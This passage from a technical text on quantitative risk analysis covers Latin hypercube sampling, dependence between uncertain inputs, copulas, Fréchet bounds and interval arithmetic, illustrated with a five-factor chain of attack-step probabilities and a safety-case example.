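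The matching can still produce correlated inputs by chance. In this design, high values of $x_1$ tend to be paired with low values of $x_2$ (rank correlation −0.4), which is part of why the average came out low. Swiler and Wyss describe Iman and Conover's remedy, which rearranges the values within each column until the correlations are close to zero, without changing the values themselves.

McKay and colleagues tested their method on a program that simulated the loss of pressure in a burst water pipe. It had four uncertain inputs, including the roughness of the pipe and the number of bubbles in the water. They estimated the average pressure from 16 runs chosen at random, 16 chosen by splitting each input at its median and sampling every combination of halves, and 16 chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. They repeated this 50 times to see how much the estimates varied. The standard deviation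 of the Latin hypercube estimates was roughly a quarter of that of the random ones, so by the square-root rule, random sampling would have needed about 256 runs to do as well.

They also proved that Latin hypercube sampling does no worse than random sampling, on average, when the output only rises or only falls as each input increases. This holds for estimates of the mean and of any point on the cumulative distribution. The five-factor chain meets the condition because raising any factor raises the product.

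### Why it helps less in the tails

McKay and colleagues' theorem doesn't reveal how large the gain is. Stein answered this in 1987, in *Large Sample Properties of Simulations Using Latin Hypercube Sampling*. As Drew and Homem-de-Mello set out the argument, any model of $d$ independent inputs splits into a constant, a separate contribution from each input, and a remainder:

$$g(x_1, \dots, x_d) = \mu + g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d) + g_{\text{resid}}(x_1, \dots, x_d).$$

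A model's output consists of an additive part, which is the sum of the inputs' separate contributions, and a remainder. With many runs, the sampling error from the additive part practically vanishes in a Latin hypercube estimate, so the estimate's variance depends only on the remainder.

The hand-worked design shows why. The average of $\ln x_1 + \ln x_2$ over the five runs is the average of $\ln x_1$ plus the average of $\ln x_2$, however the values are paired. Only the spread of values within each column matters, and the slices keep that spread even. The median product estimated from the average of the logarithms is about 5% too low with this design, while five random draws would typically miss by about 27%.

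The logarithm of the five-factor chain is additive, so Latin hypercube sampling suits it perfectly, but the product itself is only partly additive. The variance of one factor divided by the square of its mean is $c = e^{0.421^2} - 1 = 0.194$. In the same units, the product has variance $(1+c)^5 - 1 = 1.43$, of which the factors' separate contributions make up $5c = 0.97$. Latin hypercube sampling removes this additive part, which is 68% of the sampling variance of the mean. A similar calculation gives smaller gains for the chance of exceeding a limit.

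| Estimate | Sampling variance removed | Random runs needed to match 1,000 Latin hypercube runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of $\ln Y$ | Practically all | Far more than 1,000, and growing with the design |
| Mean of $Y$ | 68% | 3,100 |
| Chance that $Y$ exceeds 0.001 | 42% | 1,700 |
| Chance that $Y$ exceeds 0.0106 | 0.7% | 1,010 |

The product exceeds 0.0106 only when several factors are high in the same run. Even when one factor is at 0.4, its 95th percentile, the chance of exceeding 0.0106 is only about 0.04%. The slices ensure that every factor takes high values the right number of times, but random matching determines whether those values coincide. Latin hypercube sampling is therefore barely better than ordinary sampling for rare disasters.

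### Replicated designs

The runs in a Latin hypercube design aren't independent, because a value drawn from one slice rules out another from the same slice. The formula $s/\sqrt{N}$ will usually overstate the error, and there is no simple way to estimate the error from a single design. Analysts usually make several independent designs and compare their results. Suppose five designs of 200 runs each give means of 0.00047, 0.00051, 0.00050, 0.00053 and 0.00049. Their average is 0.00050 and their standard deviation is 0.000022, so the standard error of the average is $0.000022/\sqrt{5} = 0.00001$. Five designs give only a rough estimate of the error, but that is usually enough.

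*Illustration of Sampling-Based Methods for Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis* (Helton and Davis, 2001) compares Monte Carlo and Latin hypercube sampling on test problems using replicated samples, and finds that Latin hypercube results tend to vary less from one sample to the next. Replication is also practical for big models. Helton and Davis's 2002 report describes the 1996 assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US nuclear waste repository, which had 57 uncertain inputs. The analysts ran three samples of 100 draws each, compared the results to check that they were stable, then pooled all 300.

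### Nested sampling

Nested sampling, also called two-dimensional or second-order Monte Carlo, separates aleatory and epistemic uncertainty with two loops. The outer loop draws values for the epistemic quantities, and the inner loop simulates the aleatory variation for each set of values. For the structure that Li and colleagues analysed, the outer loop would draw a mean load, and the inner loop would draw thousands of strengths and loads and count the failures. Each outer draw gives one failure probability, and these probabilities form a distribution. However, 1,000 outer draws with 10,000 inner draws each require ten million runs. The five-factor chain needs no inner loop, because each product is already the probability that an attack succeeds. Where both loops are needed, the choice of which inputs go in each may affect the results considerably. Simon (1999), in *Two-Dimensional Monte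 Carlo Simulation and Beyond*, applied four methods to data from one contaminated site in the US: a single loop, two nested versions that treated different inputs as uncertain, and a simulation of individual exposures. The estimates of high-end risk ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0033.

### Errors that more runs do not reduce

More runs reduce only sampling error. With 10,000 runs, the mean of the five-factor chain has a standard error of 0.000006. Replacing the lognormal shape with the maximum entropy histogram moves the mean from 0.00050 to 0.00080, a change about 50 times the standard error. Correcting for ordinary overconfidence moves it to 0.0010. Increasing the number of runs to a million would make the standard error ten times smaller but would not reduce the errors from the choice of shape or from overconfidence.

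Precise output can hide uncertainty in the inputs. A program that reports a mean of 0.0004988 after a million runs has calculated correctly, but the last three digits reflect only the assumptions entered. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* accepts the method as a viable tool "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions". An analyst can run the model twice with different random numbers, and if the results differ too little to affect the decision, further effort is better spent on the inputs than on more runs.

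### What Monte Carlo methods cannot do

Some critics think Monte Carlo methods have problems beyond poor inputs. *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (Ferson, 1996) describes four limits and illustrates them with small problems.

- **They need a great deal of information.** Whatever the analyst doesn't know about the inputs, their dependence or the form of the model has to become an assumption, often an unstated one. Most software of the time, including the popular packages Crystal Ball and @Risk, assumed independence by default.
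- **They cannot carry partial ignorance through a calculation.** Suppose $A$ lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and $B$ is lognormal with a median of 5 and a relative spread of 0.2. If the analyst gives $A$ a uniform distribution, the chance that $AB$ is below 1 comes out at about 15%. But if $A$ is really 0.2, the chance is 50%.
- **They cannot show that a risk is no higher than some level.** Ferson multiplies two lognormal inputs with medians of 2 and 5. Assuming independence, the product exceeds 14 with probability 6.5%. Without that assumption, the probability could be anything from 0 to 25%, even though the analyst knows both distributions exactly.
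- **They cannot work backwards.** A regulator may know the acceptable distribution of risk $C$ and the distribution of exposure $A$, and want the distribution of $B$ for which $AB = C$. Sampling $C/A$ with independent draws gives the wrong answer. In Ferson's example the logarithms of $A$ and $C$ have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. The correct figure for $B$ is 0.173, but independent sampling gives 0.224, and multiplying that $B$ by $A$ produces a $C$ that is too spread out.

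Ferson's colleagues in risk analysis did not all share his view of partial ignorance. He asked a mailing list a simpler question: what is the product of one number between 0.2 and 0.4 and another between 0.3 and 0.5? About two-thirds of the 55 people who replied gave only the range 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third wanted a probabilistic answer, and most of those described a Monte Carlo calculation with uniform inputs.

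Ferson himself reports the main reply, which is again the Bayesian, or subjectivist, view that a probability expresses belief. His argument assumes that a probability is a frequency, a view he admits most probability theorists have given up. Some subjectivists go further and reject nested sampling, because they see no reason to separate ignorance from variation. Morgan and Henrion, whom Ferson quotes, think the frequency view would make probability almost useless for real decisions outside games of chance.

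Ferson answers that public health decisions shouldn't rest on an analyst's private beliefs, however well trained the analyst. Computing with such beliefs would give only "a formal calculation of suspicions". His argument is strong for pollutants, because exposure varies across a population and researchers could measure it. It is weaker for the five-factor chain, because nobody has a population of comparable attacks to count. A strict frequentist could therefore say very little about the 11%, but a regulator still has to make a decision.

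One could also blame the analyst rather than the method. Ferson largely accepts this argument, but he doubts that Monte Carlo analysis would be much use in practice without the convenient assumptions he objects to. The argument works well for backward calculation. $C$ depends on $A$ by definition, so drawing them independently is a mistake, and Ferson describes a technique, deconvolution, that avoids it. For uncertain input distributions, he lists nested sampling as one possible remedy, although the analyst must then choose distributions for the outer loop.

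The objection that Monte Carlo methods are limited in what they can show about the size of a risk is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on what probability means. A subjectivist also needs a joint distribution for the five factors, but the expert supplied only five separate distributions, and the analyst assumed that the factors were independent. If the expert would reject that assumption, the 11% is neither a frequency nor the expert's belief.

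## Dependence between inputs

The five-factor chain has an 11% chance of exceeding the regulator's limit if the factors are independent. If one unknown, such as the attackers' skill, affects all five, the chance is higher.

### Events that go together and errors that go together

Two events in an attack are dependent when success at one changes the probability of success at the other. Suppose 100 attackers each try two steps, 20 succeed at each step, and 10 succeed at both. Multiplying the two success rates gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, but the true share is 0.10. The correct calculation uses the conditional probability of success at step 2 given success at step 1. Half of the 20 attackers who succeeded at step 1 also succeeded at step 2, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The five-factor chain already accounts for this dependence because its factors are conditional probabilities.

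Errors in the estimates can depend on each other even when every factor is a conditional probability. For example, all five conditional probabilities could be too low for the same reason. Suppose each factor is either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal chances, so that each averages 0.2. If five independent unknowns decide the five values, the mean of the product is $0.2^5 = 0.00032$. If a single unknown, such as the quality of the attackers' tools, decides all of them, the product is either $0.1^5 = 0.00001$ or $0.3^5 = 0.00243$, and the mean is 0.00122, almost four times as high.

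An expert who gave one probability per step could in principle allow for this. Success at step 1 would be evidence of good tools, so the expert would raise the probability for step 2 from 0.2 to 0.25, then use 0.28, 0.293 and 0.298 for the remaining steps. Multiplied together with the 0.2 for step 1, these give 0.00122. But the expert in the five-factor chain gave a range for each true success rate, so whoever combines the ranges has to make the adjustment.

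*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) similarly notes that dependence can arise because the variables in a model are correlated, or because an analyst is examining uncertainty about the model's parameters.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies between event probabilities. One proposal they review multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. Making the second and third probabilities conditional accounts for dependence between the events, but an analyst who underrates AI systems in general could still set all three too low.

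### Covariance and the mean of a product

For two uncertain quantities $X$ and $Y$,

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X, Y),$$

where $E$ denotes the mean. The covariance is the average of $(X - E[X])(Y - E[Y])$, and is positive when the two quantities tend to be above their means together and below them together. When a single unknown sets two factors to 0.1 or 0.3, both are always 0.1 above their means or both 0.1 below. The covariance is therefore 0.01, and the mean of the product is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05.

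If $X$ and $Y$ are lognormal, their logarithms have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and the correlation between those logarithms is $\rho$, the formula becomes

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y]\,e^{\rho\sigma^2}.$$

In the five-factor chain, $\sigma$ is 0.421, and a correlation of 0.5 multiplies the mean of the product by 1.093 for each pair of factors. Five factors form ten pairs, so the mean increases by a factor of $1.093^{10} = 2.43$, from 0.00050 to 0.0012.

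The spread grows as well. The variance of $\ln Y$ is

$$5\sigma^2 + 20\rho\sigma^2,$$

because each of the ten pairs counts twice. With $\rho = 0.5$, the standard deviation is 1.63, compared with 0.94 under independence. The table shows what happens to the chain when every pair of log factors has the same correlation.

| Correlation | 90% range | Mean | Chance above 0.001 | Chance above 0.0106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
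| 0 (independent) | 0.000068 to 0.0015 | 0.00050 | 11% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 0.00004 to 0.0026 | 0.00071 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.000022 to 0.0047 | 0.0012 | 24% | 1.6% |
| 1 (perfect positive dependence) | 0.00001 to 0.0102 | 0.0029 | 29% | 4.8% |

The median is 0.00032 in every row, so an analyst who reported only the median would never notice the dependence. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) warn in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* that a false assumption of independence can leave the middle of the output roughly right and the tails badly wrong. Here, the probability that the product exceeds 0.0106 rises from 1 in 10,000 under independence to about 1 in 60 at a correlation of 0.5.

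The mean matters to the regulator because it is the probability that the next attack succeeds, after accounting for uncertainty about the factors. The mean exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000 once the correlation rises to about 0.39.

Under perfect positive dependence, all five factors are always at the same percentile. A program can simulate this by drawing one random number per run and using it for every factor. At the 95th percentile, each factor is 0.4 and the product is 0.0102. No other dependence between these five distributions gives a higher mean. However, about 4% of that mean comes from factor values above 1, which are impossible. Each factor exceeds 1 as rarely as before, but now all five do so at once, and their product can be very large.

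### Rank correlation and the Iman–Conover method

The ordinary, or Pearson, correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. It measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so taking logarithms changes it. Suppose the logarithms of two damages are jointly normal, each with a standard deviation of 2, and have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation between the damages themselves is then only 0.12. Rank correlation replaces each value with its position in order of size, then correlates the positions. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order, so the rank correlation in this example is 0.48 for both the damages and their logarithms.

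Iman and Conover's *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, written for the NRC, gives a way to produce a chosen rank correlation between inputs, whatever their distributions.

1. Draw $N$ values of each input as if the inputs were independent, and put each input in its own column.
2. Make a second table of the same size. Take $N$ numbers with mean zero, which Iman and Conover call scores, copy them into every column and shuffle each column separately.
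3. Combine the columns of the second table so that they have the target correlations. For two columns $a$ and $b$ and a target $r$, replace $b$ with $ra + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,b$.
4. Rearrange each input column so that its values have the same order of size, row by row, as the matching column of scores.

In the two-factor, five-run Latin hypercube design from the previous section, the last step rearranges the $x_2$ column, which changes the rank correlation from −0.4 to +0.5.

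| Run | $x_1$ | $x_2$ before | $x_2$ after | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.201 | 0.149 | 0.114 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.241 | 0.209 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.366 | 0.114 | 0.241 | 0.042 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.209 | 0.149 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.280 | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.096 | 0.096 |

The average product rises from 0.044 to 0.050. The method only reorders values within each column, so each input keeps its own distribution and a Latin hypercube design keeps one value in every slice (SAS, 2021).

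Ferson and colleagues thought in 2004 that this was probably the most widely used method of correlating inputs in Monte Carlo work, although they cite critics who found it ad hoc. The resulting correlations can differ from those the analyst specified, so Henke (2021), in *Improvements on the Development of Correlated Input Variables for Monte Carlo Simulation*, judges the method by how close the final linear and rank correlations come to the specified ones. The manual for *cornode*, an R function that applies the method, tells users to check the final correlations for the same reason.

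The target correlations must also be possible in combination. For example, five factors cannot all have a correlation of −0.3 with each other, because the variance formula above would give their sum a variance of $5\sigma^2 - 6\sigma^2$, which is negative. In general, the table of correlations must be positive semi-definite, meaning that no weighted sum of the inputs has a negative variance. Correlations from a single complete dataset always meet this condition, but guesses or figures from several studies may not. *The Iman-Conover Method*, a technical guide from aggregate, advises checking the table first, and Ferson and colleagues found that some commercial packages of their time did not check it.

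### Copulas and Sklar's theorem

A correlation does not fully describe how two inputs depend on each other. Ferson and colleagues take two quantities that are each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25, and suppose their correlation is zero. If the two are independent, their sum is below 14 with probability 12.5%. But many other patterns of dependence also have zero correlation, and under these the probability can be anything from zero to about 40%.

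A copula describes the whole pattern. It is a joint distribution for percentiles, so each of its variables is uniform between 0 and 1. By Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution $H$ of inputs with cumulative distributions $F_1, \dots, F_n$ has the form

$$H(x_1, \dots, x_n) = C\big(F_1(x_1), \dots, F_n(x_n)\big)$$

for some copula $C$. The theorem also works in reverse, so an analyst can combine any copula with any set of input distributions and get a valid joint distribution. This means that the expert's five ranges and the dependence between them are separate choices. For two inputs at percentiles $u$ and $v$, independence is the copula $uv$ and perfect positive dependence is the smaller of $u$ and $v$.

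The Gaussian copula is the pattern of dependence found in a multivariate normal distribution. Ferson and colleagues describe how to sample from it.

1. Convert each rank correlation $s$ into an ordinary correlation, $r = 2\sin(\pi s/6)$.
2. Draw standard normal values $z_1, \dots, z_n$ with those correlations.
3. Find the percentile of each $z_i$ in the normal distribution, and take the value at the same percentile of input $i$.

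With lognormal factors, this procedure gives exactly the correlated versions of the five-factor chain in the table above.

The Gaussian copula lacks tail dependence. Werner and colleagues define two inputs as upper tail dependent if the probability that one is above a high percentile, given that the other is, stays above zero as the percentile approaches 100. For a Gaussian copula with correlation 0.5, this probability is 24% at the 95th percentile, 13% at the 99th and 5% at the 99.9th, and it keeps falling towards zero. Extreme values therefore become almost independent. This may poorly describe a disaster in which one unforeseen breakthrough makes every step easy. A copula built in the same way from Student's t distribution does have tail dependence. With four degrees of freedom and the same correlation, the probability levels off at about 25%.

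Two copulas can have the same rank correlation but give different chances of an extreme result. An analyst who knows only the correlation still has to choose a family of copulas, and that choice may affect the chance of an extreme result more than a small change in the correlation would.

### Modelling the shared cause

Often the analyst knows why the factors would be wrong together, and can put the reason into the model. Suppose the shared cause is attacker skill, $S$, and each factor also has its own source of error, $E_i$. If all of these are independent standard normal values, then

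$$\ln x_i = \ln 0.2 + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,S + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,E_i\right)$$

gives every factor the same distribution as before and every pair of log factors the correlation $\rho$. Each run draws one value of $S$ for all five factors and a separate $E_i$ for each.

With $\rho = 0.5$, this reproduces the third row of the table and also shows how useful research on attackers would be. If skill turned out to be at its 95th percentile, the median of the product would be 0.0037, nearly four times the regulator's limit. If skill turned out to be average, the 90% range would shrink from 0.000022–0.0047 to about 0.00011–0.00096, entirely below the limit. A correlation entered directly into a program gives the same output distribution but doesn't show what to investigate.

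Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for AI risks with several interacting causes. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which, with a conditional probability distribution for each variable. Critics can see the assumed causes in the diagram. But Werner and colleagues note that the number of probabilities an expert must supply grows exponentially with the number of causes acting on a variable.

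Ferson and colleagues doubt that replacing correlations with causes is always practical, though some analysts think modellers should always do it. They report that Analytica, a modelling package, had no feature for entering correlations, so its users had to work out the causes first. For a rocket explosion at Cape Canaveral that might start a wildfire in the Everglades, the analyst would need a model of how the rocket breaks into fragments and another of how wind, humidity and dry vegetation vary together. It takes less work to split the problem into groups within which independence is more plausible, for instance by analysing criminal gangs and state hackers separately.

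### Fréchet bounds for events

An analyst may have no information about dependence at all. For events, it is still possible to put limits on the joint probability. If $n$ events have probabilities $a_1, \dots, a_n$, then

$$\max(0,\; a_1 + \dots + a_n - (n-1)) \;\le\; P(\text{all occur}) \;\le\; \min(a_1, \dots, a_n).$$

Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that these limits are the tightest possible without information about dependence.

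Suppose a developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, needs ten claims to be true, and each is 95% probable. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten hold is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If their dependence is unknown, the probability can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is lowest when no two claims are ever false together, because the ten 5% chances of a false claim then add up to 50%. It is highest when the claims are either all true or all false, because the chance that any claim is false is then 5%.

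Touzet and colleagues point out that simple ways of combining the claims in a safety case often assume the claims are independent. In this example, that assumption may be cautious. If any dependence between the claims is positive, the probability that all ten hold is between 60%, the value under independence, and 95%.

Assuming independence is also dangerous for safeguards that back each other up. If two safeguards each fail 5% of the time, independence implies that both fail 0.25% of the time, but with dependence both could fail as much as 5% of the time, which is the upper Fréchet bound. Ferson and colleagues cite a reactor safety handbook which says that failures with a common cause, such as a fire, often dominate random hardware failures.

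Dependence hardly affects the lower limit on the probability that several nearly certain claims are all true. To be 95% sure of all ten claims, a developer needs each to be 99.49% probable if they are independent, and 99.5% probable if their dependence is unknown. The bounds are nearly useless for unlikely events. For example, five steps that each have an overall probability of 0.2 could all succeed with any probability from zero to 0.2. Multiplying the conditional probabilities of successive steps gives the exact probability that all succeed, so the bounds are not needed in that case.

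Partial knowledge of dependence can narrow the bounds a great deal. Ferson and colleagues analyse a pressurised tank that ruptures if the tank is faulty, if a particular relay fails, or if a pressure switch fails together with any one of three backup parts. Assuming independence, the chance of a rupture is about 0.000035 each time the pump runs. With no assumptions about dependence, the range is 0.00003 to 0.00014. Specifying how several of the parts depend on each other, including a weak correlation between the switch and its backups, narrows the range to 0.00003499 to 0.00003504. Dropping only the assumption about the switch and its backups raises the upper limit back to 0.000135. Almost all of the uncertainty therefore comes from the dependence between the switch and its backups, which is the relationship to investigate.

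### Asking experts about dependence

Experts don't have to state a correlation. Werner and colleagues describe a common alternative, which asks about one quantity after revealing something about another. For the five-factor chain, the question could be: "Suppose the first factor turned out to be above your median of 0.2. How probable is it that the second is above 0.2 as well?" An answer of 50% means the expert would learn nothing about the second factor. With a Gaussian copula, an answer $p$ implies a correlation of

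$$r = \sin\left(\pi(p - \tfrac{1}{2})\right).$$

An answer of two-thirds gives a correlation of 0.5. If the expert gave the same answer for every pair, the mean of the chain would be 0.00086 for an answer of 60% and 0.0017 for 75%. An answer above about 63% would put the mean over the regulator's limit, and probably few experts can confidently tell 60% from 65%.

The evidence on how well people answer such questions is mixed. Werner and colleagues review an experiment in which MBA students judged how pairs of quantities, such as height and weight, were related. Asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth of six methods for accuracy and was among the worst for coherence, meaning that some answers could not all be true together. In another study, giving people a table of joint probabilities to fill in improved their answers considerably.

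A different question gave the most accurate answers in an experiment that compared several methods on pairs such as male and female life expectancy. The experimenters told people the exact value of one quantity and asked for new percentiles for the other. None of the answers were incoherent. For the five-factor chain, the analyst would tell the expert that the first factor is really 0.4 and ask for a new median for the second. If the expert stays at 0.2, the implied correlation is zero. A new median of 0.28 implies a correlation of 0.5, and 0.4 implies perfect dependence. Asking both this question and the earlier one is a useful check, because an expert who answers two-thirds to the earlier question and 0.2 to this one has contradicted themselves.

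Neither question gives much information about the tails. Werner and colleagues describe a method for the tails in which experts first list what could make one loss extremely large. They then judge the probability of each cause given such a loss, and the probability that the cause would make the other loss extreme too. The actuaries who tried it reportedly found it easy. *Sequential refined partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (Werner, 2018) presents a way for experts to describe the whole joint distribution without choosing a family of copulas, with terrorism insurance as the example.

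When several experts have each estimated every factor, the analyst can also pick one expert at random for each run and use all of that expert's estimates, which preserves each expert's general optimism or pessimism.

### Reporting results when dependence is unknown

If nobody can answer these questions, Ferson and colleagues think analysts should default to assuming nothing about dependence. This is easy to do for the mean of the five-factor chain, which lies between 0.00050 and 0.0029 if the factors can only be positively dependent. An analyst could report both ends of this range, the mean of 0.0012 at a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation of 0.39 at which the mean passes the limit. The regulator then only has to judge whether the true correlation is likely to be above or below 0.39, which is easier than estimating it.

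The chance that the product exceeds the limit of 0.001 rises from 11% under independence to 29% under perfect positive dependence, and some less regular patterns of dependence raise it further. Finding the maximum requires bounds on the whole distribution, as in the calculations with probability boxes. An analyst who has run only the cases in the table should therefore report 29% as the result for perfect dependence, not as the worst case.

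## Carrying intervals through a model

An analyst who trusts neither the input distributions nor any assumption about dependence can describe each input by its lowest and highest possible values. Interval arithmetic then gives the lowest and highest values of the output.

### The rules

For inputs between $a$ and $b$ and between $c$ and $d$, the rules are

$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\;b+d]$$

$$[a,b]-[c,d]=[a-d,\;b-c]$$

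$$[a,b]\times[c,d]=[\min(ac,ad,bc,bd),\;\max(ac,ad,bc,bd)]$$

$$[a,b]\div[c,d]=[a,b]\times[1/d,\;1/c],$$

where the last rule requires that $[c,d]$ does not contain zero. Each rule picks the most extreme combination of end points. The smallest difference, for example, comes from the smallest first number and the largest second one. If all the numbers are positive, multiplication simplifies to $[ac, bd]$.

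In the five-factor chain, multiplying two factors gives 0.01 to 0.16, a third makes it 0.001 to 0.064, and all five give

$$[0.1,\,0.4]^5=[0.00001,\;0.01024].$$

The top of this range is about ten times the regulator's limit of 0.001 and the bottom is a hundredth of it, so the interval alone cannot show whether the attack is over the limit.

Interval programs round the lower end down and the upper end up, because ordinary rounding can cut off possible values. Rounded this way to three significant digits, the top of the range is 0.0103, not 0.0102.

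Intervals also avoid the problem that uniform distributions have with changes of scale, because "1 to 10 years between attacks" and "0.1 to 1 attacks per year" mean the same thing.

### Sure bounds and 90% ranges

If all five factors are certain to lie between 0.1 and 0.4, their product is certain to lie between 0.00001 and 0.01024, whatever the dependence between them. Dependence can only narrow this range, by ruling out some combinations of values. In *Towards Puffin*, Gray, De Angelis and Ferson (2021) multiply a number between 2 and 3 by a number between 4 and 5. The product lies between 8 and 15, but if low values of one number always come with high values of the other, it lies between 10 and 12. An analyst who ignores dependence may therefore report a range that is too wide, but never one that is too narrow.

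The expert in the five-factor chain gave 90% ranges, though, so each has a 10% chance of missing its true value. If the misses are independent, the probability that all five ranges contain their true values is $0.9^5 = 0.59$. If nothing is known about dependence, that probability is still at least $1 - 5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, by the Fréchet bound.

The product interval does better than these figures suggest, because the product can stay inside it when a factor strays outside its own range. If $x_1$ is 0.5 and the other factors are 0.2, the product is 0.0008, well within the interval. How much better depends on the dependence. Under perfect positive dependence all five factors leave their ranges together, so the interval contains the true product 90% of the time. If the factors are independent and lognormal, each end of the interval is

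$$\frac{5\ln 2}{0.942}=3.68$$

standard deviations from the middle of the distribution of $\ln Y$, and the interval contains the true product about 99.98% of the time.

So an analyst who multiplies the ends of five 90% ranges cannot assume the result is a 90% range. To guarantee at least 90% coverage however the factors depend on each other, the analyst could ask the expert for 98% ranges. Each range would then have a 2% chance of missing, so the chance that at least one of the five misses would be at most 10%. With the lognormal shape, each factor would run from 0.075 to 0.53 and the product from 0.0000024 to 0.043.

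These figures assume a well-calibrated expert. If the expert's ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, the product interval contains the true product 60% of the time when the errors are perfectly positively dependent, and still over 90% of the time when they are independent. The Fréchet bound falls to zero, so it no longer guarantees any coverage.

### When a variable appears twice

Suppose an attacker tries a step twice, with the same unknown probability $p$ of success each time. The chance that the first try succeeds and the second fails is $p(1-p)$. If $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.4, then $1-p$ is between 0.6 and 0.9, and the multiplication rule gives 0.06 to 0.36. But $p(1-p)$ rises as $p$ goes from 0.1 to 0.4, so the true range is 0.09 to 0.24. The 0.36 comes from multiplying 0.4 by 0.9, which would require $p$ to be 0.4 and 0.1 at once.

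Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2007), in *Experimental Uncertainty Estimation and Statistics for Data Having Interval Uncertainty*, point out that this mistake is less serious for intervals than for probabilities. Interval arithmetic can only overstate the range, whereas a probabilistic calculation that treats $p$ as independent of itself can understate the tails. If $p$ has the lognormal distribution from the five-factor chain, the chance that both tries succeed, $p^2$, has a 5% probability of exceeding 0.16, because $p$ has a 5% probability of exceeding 0.4. An analyst who draws a separate $p$ for each try will get 1% instead.

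Repetition does no harm if the variable pushes the output in the same direction each time, as in $p + p + p$. Otherwise, the neatest remedy is to rewrite the formula so that the variable appears only once. Completing the square gives

$$p(1-p)=\tfrac14-\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

Here $p - \tfrac12$ is between −0.4 and −0.1, so its square is between 0.01 and 0.16, and the result is between 0.09 and 0.24, which is the correct range. Similarly, the rules give 0.16 to 0.76 for the chance of at least one success in two tries when it is written as $p + (1-p)p$, but 0.19 to 0.64 when it is written as $1-(1-p)^2$. A formula in which every variable appears only once always gives the tightest possible bounds, but many formulas can't be put in that form.

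Subdivision works on any formula. The analyst cuts the range of $p$ into pieces, applies the rules to each piece and combines the results. For $p(1-p)$, three equal pieces give 0.08 to 0.28, and thirty give 0.089 to 0.244. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs, since cutting five inputs into ten pieces each makes 100,000 combinations.

If the output only rises or only falls as each input increases, the analyst can skip the rules and run the model at the corners, where every input is at one end of its range. Five inputs have 32 corners, but the five-factor chain needs only two of them because raising any factor raises the product. This method works even for a program whose code the analyst cannot read, but it fails if the output peaks inside an input's range. For example, when $p$ ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, $p(1-p)$ is 0.09 and 0.16 at the ends but reaches its maximum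 of 0.25 at $p = 0.5$.

For such models an analyst can use an optimisation program to search for the lowest and highest outputs. The search may stop at a local minimum or maximum and give too narrow a range, whereas interval arithmetic can give one that is too wide. Where both methods are practical, the true range lies between their results. Ferson and colleagues report that no general algorithm can find the tightest bounds quickly when there are many inputs.

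### Ignorance and variability

In *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, Ferson and Ginzburg (1996) argue that analysts should use interval analysis for ignorance and probability theory for variability, and that the wrong choice can give erroneous results. On this view, intervals are more than a fallback for analysts who lack distributions. Ferson and Ginzburg also object that nested sampling often requires unjustified assumptions.

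Probability theory works well for variability because high and low values offset each other. If a company receives 1,000 phishing emails and each has a known, independent 10% chance of being opened, there is a 90% chance that staff open between 84 and 116. Interval arithmetic would give a range of 0 to 1,000, which is correct but ignores the known probability and the independence.

Now take twelve unknown constants, each somewhere between 0 and 1, and ask for their average. Interval arithmetic puts it anywhere from 0 to 1. An analyst who gives each constant an independent uniform distribution gets an average with a standard deviation of

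$$\frac{1/\sqrt{12}}{\sqrt{12}}=\frac{1}{12},$$

and a 90% range of 0.36 to 0.64. With 100 constants the range would shrink to 0.45 to 0.55. Yet the analyst knows nothing more about any of them, and the constants don't vary, so there are no highs and lows to offset each other over repeated trials. Ferson, who showed the biosecurity board a similar example with a long row of uniform inputs, asked, "Where does this surety come from?"

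The problem is worse in the tails. If the twelve constants have independent uniform distributions, the chance that their average exceeds 0.9 is about 1 in 54 million, although nothing in the evidence rules out an average that high. Gray and colleagues give a similar example in which something bad happens if five such unknowns add up to 4.5 or more. The estimated probability from a million random runs is about 0.00025, but Gray and colleagues doubt that anyone should be confident the event is so rare.

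### The Bayesian answer

Bayesians reply that probability can describe ignorance perfectly well. In *Uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment*, Winkler (1996) argues that at a basic level "uncertainty is uncertainty". He accepts that distinguishing types of uncertainty can draw attention to real modelling problems, but would rather tackle them directly. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. They were responding to challenge problems from a 2002 workshop on uncertain expert knowledge, and thought the problems did not represent what experts can realistically provide.

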